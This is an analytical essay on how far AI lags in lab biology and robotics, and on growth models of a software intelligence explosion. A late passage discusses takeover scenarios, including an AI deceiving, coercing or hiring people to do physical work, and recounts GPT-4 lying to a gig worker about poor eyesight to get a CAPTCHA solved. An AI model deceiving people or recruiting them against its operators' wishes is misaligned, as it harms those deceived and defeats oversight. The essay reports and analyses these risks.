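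Real laboratory results are also messier than those used to test AI. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Scientists tend to publish their clearest images, but their everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

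Slow feedback holds back novices as well as models. An experiment may take days to fail, and it may not be clear which of many steps went wrong. A novice with eight weeks gets only a few chances to learn from mistakes, and following a wrong answer from an AI can use up one of them.

### Newer models, video and automated laboratories

The models in the big trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, because better advice should help more people start with a workable plan. But it predicts people's performance from tests of models, and such predictions were too optimistic about AI in 2025.

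If all 60 people in the AI group who requested supplies for that task had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That would still have been fewer than a third of the 77 people in the group. This rough illustration also assumes that the people with bad plans were as capable in the laboratory as the others, but nobody knows whether they were.

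The participants' reliance on YouTube suggests that video might convey some of the skill that text cannot. Hong and colleagues say augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the user sees, might also help. The pilot at Los Alamos gives reason for caution. Its researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but people found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Those were early tools, and AISI's results on photographs suggest that models have since become much better at interpreting what they are shown.

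Automated laboratories would do the work that now needs skilled hands. Their users may therefore need less expertise, but only because other people have already supplied it. In AutoDNA, a laboratory built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished the supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals.

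More flexible laboratory robots are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that controls a robot arm at a laboratory bench, but most of its tests were simulated, and the physical ones covered four tasks on one type of robot. Its developers expect real laboratories to add contamination, drifting instruments and failures nobody planned for. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra include a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, in which the model must operate instruments and recover from mistakes without help. The test assumes a well-resourced, advanced facility, and according to Turner, the company has not yet decided what result would cause concern.

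Some specialists think the debate puts too much weight on hands-on skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that inexperience is a weak form of security. They are right that an obstacle people can overcome with practice should not be the main defence. In the trial, however, inexperience was a real obstacle for most novices over eight weeks, even though the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

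METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models during it. METR also wants trials with teams of experts, although experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. Experts already have the practical skills that novices lack and are better at spotting wrong answers, so the results for novices could seriously underestimate how much AI would help experts.

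### How far biology is ahead of robotics

AI is clearly more advanced in biological knowledge than in robotics. The best models score nearly three times as high as virologists on a test of practical virology, while general-purpose robots remain worse than most people at housework. It is hard to tell which field is improving faster. A rise in test scores from 52% to 61% in about seven months cannot be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how much harder the remaining questions are.

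In design work, AI for biology is ahead of robotics on tasks where laboratories have already produced plenty of data, such as predicting protein structures. The lead is less certain for new designs, because a computer can propose them much faster than anyone can test them. Progress in general AI research could make proposing designs considerably faster without speeding up testing much.

Laboratory work is not clearly ahead of robotics. Automating it is largely a robotics problem, made easier because labs are tidy and harder because samples can die. But people can do the physical work that robots can't, so AI could make biology more dangerous even if robotics made no progress. How soon that happens depends on uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to do the work. The best estimate is still the one from 2025, of a modest benefit for novices using models that are now several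 generations old.

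## Robotics: how far behind, and would faster software close the gap

Machines already do some kinds of physical work. Factory arms have welded car bodies for decades, and taxis drive themselves in some cities. Robots are much worse at manipulation (handling objects) when the room and the objects are new to them. They need this ability to clear any table rather than one particular table. In late 2026, the best systems still failed at this most of the time.

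### Success rates in unfamiliar places

From 17 September to 28 October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest tests, compared eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a feasible task using the objects there, and two systems tried it in turn on the same robot. The evaluators did not know which systems they were watching. In 5,699 comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time at any of six kinds of task, which included stacking, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. The systems together completed 30.7% of the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% of those they rated hardest.

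Robot models do far better when they are given demonstrations of the task. Nguyen and colleagues also gave five specialised robot models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. On each of three types of robot arm, the best model succeeded in 82 to 94% of trials. Other models were oddly inconsistent across tasks. One opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another put the marker away in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. On a walking humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks set for it.

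At least one of the researchers appears to have helped build MolmoAct2, which ranked first among the specialised models in all six kinds of task. That is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but it can't explain why every system did badly.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks under tightly controlled conditions. They trained ten models to do 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, taking apart Lego and capping a pen, on three types of two-armed robot. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while people steering the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. These operators were very experienced and had helped record the training data, so the comparison slightly favours them. Their success still shows that the robots' hardware was good enough for the tasks and that the limitation was the AI controlling it.

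Robots have particular trouble with long tasks and changed surroundings. In a simulated version of the test, the best model completed about 15% of the long tasks, compared with 74% for people. When Chen and colleagues varied the lighting, background and clutter, one leading model's score fell from 22 points to less than 2. *X2Real* (2026), another simulated test, found a smaller drop, from 53.9% to 34.3% for one model. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), success fell below 20% when something covered the object the robot was looking for, and to zero when it was inside a container. Models with quite different designs failed in similar ways, so a new design alone may not fix the problem.

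### What company demonstrations add

Most people know these robots from company videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, advises ignoring the videos because they may show the one success in 100 attempts, and the company may have arranged the room to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, says that humanoids doing backflips are usually following a fixed program or being controlled remotely by a person.

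A test that the robot company Figure published in September 2026 is much more informative than a video. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered. The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any intervention by a person for safety counted as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

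The headline comparison, from 9% to 56%, measures the effect of training on Figure's large collection of recordings of people, rather than a year's progress. The 9% comes from a version of the same model trained without those recordings. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), also from a Chinese news site, gives a better sign of progress. It reports that the new model did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Figure's previous model did at a single site where the company had collected data beforehand.

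| Test | Who ran it | Conditions | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboColosseum*, open part | Researchers | New tasks in many places | At most 13% in any kind of task |
| *RoboColosseum*, after practice | Researchers | Practised tasks in the same place | 82 to 94% on robot arms, 0% on a humanoid |
| *RoboDojo* | Researchers | Practised tasks, many needing precision | 12.8% |
| Helix 2.5 | Figure | Three practised chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% |

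These results are compatible. Figure's robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new, whereas in the open part of *RoboColosseum* the task could be almost anything. Figure also chose the chores and ran the test itself. If the 56% figure is accurate, it is impressive for research but would be inconvenient in a home. A robot that succeeded at each of three chores 56% of the time, independently, would finish all three less than a fifth of the time.

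### How many robots there are

Companies are building humanoids much faster than before, but estimates of how many differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two research firms' estimates of worldwide shipments in the first half of the year, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The firm with the higher estimate found that shipments had roughly quadrupled in a year. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Another Chinese industry body puts that figure above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

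Shipment counts are weak evidence of useful work. According to the industry report that Tao and Zhang describe, humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same figures, describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. A better measure would be the hours of paid work robots do without help, which none of these counts includes.

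### How a robot model turns images into movement

Most specialised robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, so it learns to predict what the person would do next.

When the robot is working, the model receives the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". It produces a set of numbers that specify where each joint should move. The cheapest arm in *RoboColosseum* needs six numbers, five for its joints and one for its gripper, while the two-armed robot needs 14. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

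This works well as long as the scene resembles the recordings. But a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulated key-insertion task, where many models carried on with the insertion even after failing to line up the key. A person would notice and start again, but successful demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

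### Why progress is slow

Recordings of robots at work are scarce, so Figure films people instead. It says it collects about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, as much as about 2,100 people would record working around the clock. The jump from 9% to 56% suggests that such recordings help a lot with simple chores.

Experts disagree about how much robots will improve with more data. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics, who thinks relying on more data is fundamentally flawed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that methods that worked for language do not work for robots. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the start-up Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.7 model folded clothes with large industrial arms after seeing folding demonstrations only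 on small, cheap ones. If skills carry over between robots like this, each new robot will need less data of its own, though the company's customers still have to supply some. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which developers upload data from their own robots and train the model further for each use.

Robots also have to react quickly. A chatbot can think about a hard question for several minutes, but a robot that has just knocked over a glass has only a fraction of a second to catch it. Developers can run a smaller model that responds faster, but it may be less capable.

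Robots' hardware is a further problem, though people disagree about how serious it is. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their software or their hardware. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with exactly the right force. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that sensors can't yet record the signals that guide a person's fingers. If he is right, even a perfect learning method would lack the data it needs. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and laser scanners in addition to cameras.

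Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than hardware does. The remote-control results in *RoboDojo* support her view for tabletop tasks, since people succeeded using the existing arms and grippers. The results are weaker evidence about jobs that depend on delicate touch, because a benchmark's designers have to choose tasks that their robots can physically do.

Robots also wear out. Lee says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't economical, however good its software is. Black notes that Agility's latest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, although their high cost still limits sales.

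### Cars and drones

Some physical AI is already advanced, including self-driving cars and military drones. But driving doesn't require manipulating objects. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, and it has only a few controls. Human drivers also produce huge amounts of data just by driving.

Even so, self-driving cars took a long time. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because someone has to build the cars and get permission to run them. METR found much slower progress in driving than in software, which fits this history, although its driving data came from Tesla's cars rather than Waymo's.

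Driving therefore supports the idea that physical AI progresses slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Waymo's cars also show that an AI system can master one physical task, such as driving across a city, without being able to do others, such as carrying a suitcase upstairs.

Military drones are a bigger problem for the claim that danger will arrive in digital domains first, because they can kill without needing robotic hands. Small drones, mostly steered by people, have caused a large share of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. Some can guide themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Flying through open air is also much easier to simulate than handling a wet towel. In 2023, Swift, a University of Zurich drone with a controller trained mainly in simulation, won races against three human champions.

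Drones also need much less reliability than household robots. Nobody would want a household robot that broke something on half of its jobs, but an army that can afford to lose cheap drones may find a 50% success rate useful. Friendly fire and harm to civilians are reasons to demand better, though some users will care about these less than others.

Robotics therefore lags mainly in manipulation and general physical labour. AI could make drones more dangerous at any point, even if household robots still couldn't handle dishes reliably. But drones need people to build, charge, arm and transport them, so a fleet of drones cannot replace a workforce.

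### Whether better general AI helps robots

Some evidence suggests that progress in general AI already carries over to robots. *RoboColosseum* compared general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with specialised robot models. In 901 comparisons, the general-purpose model got further with the task 394 times, the robot model got further 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude's progress was 12 percentage points higher than the robot models', GPT-6 Astra's was 11 points higher, and Grok's was 7.5 points lower.

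This result is surprising because the specialised models had trained on the movements of the same kinds of robot they were controlling. It suggests that understanding a scene and planning what to do are a large part of the problem, and that AI companies improve these abilities without thinking about robots. But the general models also failed at most tasks, and matching the specialists at today's level is much easier than becoming reliable.

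Software may also speed up testing, which is one of the slowest parts of robotics. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that takes a starting image and a robot's movements and predicts a video of what will happen. Across six robot models, success rates in the predicted videos closely tracked the real ones (a correlation of 0.983). Six models are a small sample, and the system received the movements in advance, so it did not have to respond as a robot changed its plan. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) still treats tests on real robots as the gold standard, because simulators get some of the physics and appearance wrong.

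### Forethought's three loops

If AI research sped up sharply, robots could benefit through better AI and through more chips to run it. Forethought divides the acceleration into three feedback loops, which it expects to start roughly in this order:

1. Software: AI finds better algorithms and training data, and the improved AI runs on the same chips.
2. Chip design: AI designs better chips, which then run more or better AI.
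3. Chip production: AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and power plants they require.

A lag in robotics hardly affects the software loop. It slows chip design only a little, because existing factories can often make the new chips, but it directly limits chip production as long as people have to do the building.

How soon the software loop could help robots depends on whether AI can learn physical work without vast amounts of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it could. In its scenario, an intelligence explosion inside a data centre makes AI superhuman at AI research, and this AI then develops a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A job that would take today's methods millions of examples might then take a few hundred.

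Forethought argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks could also work in the physical world, and that people who doubt this often confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same method, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer has also carried over from text to images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use it to learn physics. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution because they could test a method on very different digital tasks and some real-world ones, and keep changing it until it carried over.

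AI companies could collect the remaining data quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI could train on more than 300 years of experience in that job. Forethought expects some companies to refuse to share their data because it gives them an edge. But AI companies could pay well for it, or promise to use it only for the company that supplied it. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

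The distinction between a network and a learning method is a good answer to the claim that robots will always need millions of demonstrations. The comparison with people is less convincing for physical work. An adult can learn to use an unfamiliar tool in an hour, but only after years of using their hands, and with a body and brain that evolution shaped for such work. An AI with human-level learning might still need a similar period of practice first. It could perhaps get this in simulation or by pooling the experience of many robots, but a few months of video may not be enough, because a head camera doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes.

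Forethought's one-year estimate also applies only if a software explosion has happened, and it covers only learning, not building the robots. An AI that knew how to repair a power line would still need a robot that could climb the pole.

### What faster software cannot speed up

Better software can reduce the number of experiments a robot maker needs, but each one still takes time. Engineers can use a test rig to wear out a joint faster than normal, for example, but they can't calculate with certainty how a new material will behave after five years of use. Factories, supply chains and regulators add further delays.

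Suppose a useful household robot is ten years away, with four years of software work followed by six years of building, testing and getting approval. If AI made the software work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and nearly all of that time would go to the later steps. AI could shorten those steps too, by designing simpler robots or planning better factories, but probably not tenfold in every case.

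Production may be less of an obstacle than it seems, if current growth continues. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. If companies made 40,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would pass 100 million a year in 11 to 12 years. If production kept quadrupling each year, they would get there in five to six years. Few products have grown so fast for so long, and companies could sell 100 million robots only if the robots worked. Better software might therefore raise production by making the robots worth buying.

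The same reasoning suggests that faster software would matter first for robots that already exist. There are tens of thousands of them, and in *RoboDojo* people could do far more with such machines than AI could. A company could send a better model to its robots overnight. That could produce a sudden jump in what existing robots do, followed by a slower period in which factories try to keep up with demand.

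### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Cotra, who now works at METR, and Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient, which Cotra defines as AI systems being able to keep themselves running and multiply if every human died. They would have to run power stations, repair robots, mine quartz and turn it into chips. This requires much more than useful robots, and Cotra calls it a late milestone.

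Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's main reason is experience with simpler machines. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's robots, basically boxes on wheels, delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects some combination of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits. He argues that if a box on wheels takes this long, a machine that can do everything a person does will take much longer.

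He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheaper specialised machines and hire someone for the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. That makes commercial sense, but many tasks would then still need a few people long after most of the work was automated.

Cotra's forecast relies on companies automating physical and intellectual work at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent overall. She expects robotics to follow a similar pattern to software, where specialised programs did arithmetic and chess before one kind of broadly trained model learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at about the same time. General-purpose robots could likewise take over many physical jobs at about the same time. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might find a way to do physical work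 without ordinary robots, such as by using tiny machines based partly on biology. Lee doubts that this would happen quickly.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about practical knowledge. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because chips are so valuable. Where knowledge is still missing, AI might do a task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

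Cotra seems right that bad control software is the main reason current robots are not more useful, at least for tabletop tasks. Lee's argument is stronger for self-sufficiency, which requires nearly every task in a long supply chain to work without people. A robot that does 99% of the work in a mine would be very profitable, but it would not keep AI running if the mine shut down because nobody did the other 1%. Cotra's ten-year timeline therefore depends heavily on a general ability to handle unexpected problems, and a software explosion is the most plausible way to get that ability so soon.

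Lee and Cotra agree on many of the signs to watch, including the quality of robots' hands, the number of humanoids companies make, cost and ease of repair. Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Cotra was using a figure of about 10,000 a year at the time, and every estimate for the first half of 2026 alone is well above that. This slightly supports her view. The support would be much stronger if the robots were also cheap, durable and doing work that people would pay for.

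### How long robots lag, and whether the lag keeps people safe

The lag for simple, practised chores may be a few years, given Figure's results and the number of companies working on the problem. Erdil forecasts laundry-folding robots even sooner. The lag for cheap robots that last for years and can do most physical jobs seems more likely to be a decade or more. An intelligence explosion could shorten both periods, but it would probably improve robots' skill more than their durability or how many can be built. These are rough judgments, because the broadest tests are too new to show a trend.

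Even a long lag in robotics might not provide much safety from people who want to use AI to cause harm, because they can do the physical work themselves. Most cyber attacks require no physical work beyond running computers. Novices have struggled with laboratory work in biology, but a group that could hire experts would have less difficulty.

An AI system acting against its operators' wishes could also get people to work for it by hiring, persuading or threatening them, or by deceiving them about who they were working for. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, told a gig worker it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, which the model couldn't solve itself. The worker solved it without knowing that the request came from a machine. The task was trivial, and researchers carried out parts of the exchange on the model's behalf.

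Lee accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would tolerate this, and he hopes they wouldn't. But plenty of people already follow an app's instructions on where to drive and what to pick up. People might accept work directed by an AI if it looked like an ordinary job, even if they would object to serving an AI that had openly taken over.

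Whether AI could take over depends partly on how many people it would need to keep it running. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. That many people would almost certainly notice a hostile takeover, and if enough of them refused to work, the data centres would eventually stop. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Lee doubts that it could fall that far soon, because the work is spread around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile.

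The lag in robotics therefore protects people best against an AI that wants to survive without them, because such an AI would have a reason to keep people alive and the economy working until robots could take over. It protects much less against a person who wants to use AI for an attack, an AI that is reckless about its own survival, or an AI that seeks power while people go on doing the physical work. In the last case, relying on people would still limit how fast the AI could build anything, and would give some of them a chance to notice and refuse.

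## Could AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware

A software-driven intelligence explosion is the most plausible way to shorten a long lag in robotics. It could happen only if AI research kept accelerating on the chips a company already had. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard equation, and most published forecasts of an explosion use some version of it.

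### The growth model

In the equation, *A* is software efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency is rising. On the right, δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work on the same idea or wait for one another.

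The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0, a team of fixed size keeps improving its software by the same percentage each year. If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as efficient, the same team improves it at half the earlier percentage rate. Most industries seem to have a β above 0. Chan and colleagues note that these industries have kept up their rate of progress only by employing more and more researchers.

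Full automation changes the picture because better software then supplies more labour. If a company sets aside a fixed amount of compute *C* for its AI researchers, the number it can run rises in proportion to *A*. In suitable units, L = C · A, and putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β). It therefore rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

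The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* from history without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency and labour have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, *r* would be 2.

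Here *r* means λ/β, while Ord's paper uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large *L* could be from the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A day's work could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Even if it needed 100 times as much, the central estimate would be 200,000, compared with the thousands of researchers at leading companies.

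The model represents better AI as a larger amount of AI labour. Ord points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence, because every copy could stay exactly as clever as the first. Chan and colleagues also apply the model to gains in ability by assuming that a more capable system is worth proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A million mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant one, in which case the model understates what more capable AI would add.

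### Two worked cases

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research. The table shows what happens next for three combinations of λ and β. In the middle one, included for comparison, progress neither accelerates nor slows.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ−β | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| *r* | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| First doubling of efficiency | 6.4 months | 7.6 months | 8.1 months |
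| Each later doubling | 29% shorter than the last | The same | 15% longer than the last |
| Gain in efficiency after 1.6 years | 100-fold | 6-fold | Almost 5-fold |
| Pace after 1.6 years, compared with the start | 10 times | The same | About three-quarters |

When λ−β is 0.5, progress is ten times as fast after about 1.6 years. About two months later, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity, so something the model leaves out must stop the acceleration before then. When λ−β is −0.2, progress slows to half its initial pace after about 4.5 years. Efficiency has risen 32-fold by then, compared with almost 150-fold if the pace had stayed constant.

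The value of *r* shows whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ were 0.4 and β were 0.2, *r* would still be 2, but the pace would take about 4.1 years instead of 1.6 to rise tenfold.

The starting pace matters just as much. Both cases assume that research continues at the same speed right after AI takes it over, even though the company would suddenly have far more researchers. If the handover immediately made progress eight times faster, everything in the table would happen in an eighth of the time, and the accelerating case would speed up by another factor of ten in under 11 weeks.

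Even in the slowing case, progress would take about four years to fall back to its pace before the handover. By then, efficiency would have risen about 33,000-fold, if the software had that much room to improve, compared with 81-fold at the old pace. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration, but not several years of extremely fast progress.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

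The best-known estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

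Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how fast an explosion might be. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assuming that no other bottleneck appears, they find that the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

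The 17-month figure depends heavily on that value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. Ord, for instance, takes λ to be at most 1. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, the pace would take about three years to rise tenfold. Progress would still accelerate, but the explosion would be much less sudden.

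The data behind *r* have several weaknesses, which push in different directions:

- Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field to measure its research effort. But fields borrow ideas from one another. If effort grew more slowly in the neighbouring fields than in the one they counted, the true *r* is higher than their estimate, and if it grew faster, the true *r* is lower.
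- They measured how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how cheaply it can run a finished model, and nobody knows whether research pays off equally well there.
- Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, which would raise *r*.
- Companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period, which probably makes *r* look higher than it would be on fixed hardware.

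The equation itself may also break down. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The equation also implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress instantly, which can't be right, because some problems have to be solved in order and experiments take time to run.

The need for compute to run experiments is another reason for caution. If this compute mattered as much as labour, an *r* of 1.9 for both together would be only 0.95 for labour alone. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used two methods to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, but the results conflicted.

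### Forethought's forecast of size and speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this kind of model to estimate probabilities. In its scenario, a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. The company adds no chips and does not pause for safety checks. The result depends mainly on how much faster progress becomes at the handover, on *r*, and on how much room software has left to improve.

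Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times for the initial jump, with a median of 8. The evidence is mostly informed guesses. For example, five AI researchers gave estimates of 2 to 20 times for how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, and Forethought converts their average into a tenfold speed-up in software. Other methods gave 15, 21 and 28 times, so the median of 8 is deliberately cautious.

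Forethought's median for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from an estimate for computer vision by Epoch AI and makes five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
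| Researchers can't look for ideas that need more hardware | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI has already found the easier improvements | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are large and rest on little data. Without the first, the final figure would fall to about 0.6. As a check, Forethought also estimates *r* using only savings in the cost of running AI, and gets between 1 and 2. But that estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware, which would bring the whole range below 1.

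The room left for improvement is the most speculative part. Forethought estimates that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the AI researcher takes 10^28. On those figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning could be much more efficient too, since people live for only a few decades, spend most of that time on things unrelated to their job, and often learn from poor teaching. Forethought puts the total room for improvement at between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold. In the model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings.

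Forethought expresses the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. It assumes half of that progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column of the table shows the chances if the pace jumped at the handover and then stayed constant.

| Outcome | Forethought's model | Initial jump alone |
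|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year forecasts are almost the same in both columns, so they depend mostly on Forethought's guess about the initial jump and very little on whether progress accelerates afterwards. At the median values, progress barely accelerates, with each doubling of software taking about 97% as long as the one before. An *r* well above 1 matters mainly for short, extreme bursts of progress.

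The forecast therefore depends less on the disputed value of *r* than it first appears, and more on what happens before full automation. If earlier AI systems had already made research ten times faster, full automation would produce a smaller jump. When Forethought modelled a speed-up that builds gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because that version used more optimistic values for *r* and for the room left to improve. Forethought calls its forecast a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

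### Ord on growth without an asymptote

In the growth model, if *r* stays above 1, efficiency goes to infinity on a particular date (a vertical asymptote). Ord argues that this result comes from details of the equation that are easy to change.

One such detail is that the model raises *A* to a fixed power. Suppose that efficiency grew in proportion to A · log(A), which could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number rose. The growth rate would then itself grow exponentially, so progress would be faster than exponential, but efficiency would never become infinite. Taken alone, this exception is rather narrow, because a small amount of duplicated effort would remove it.

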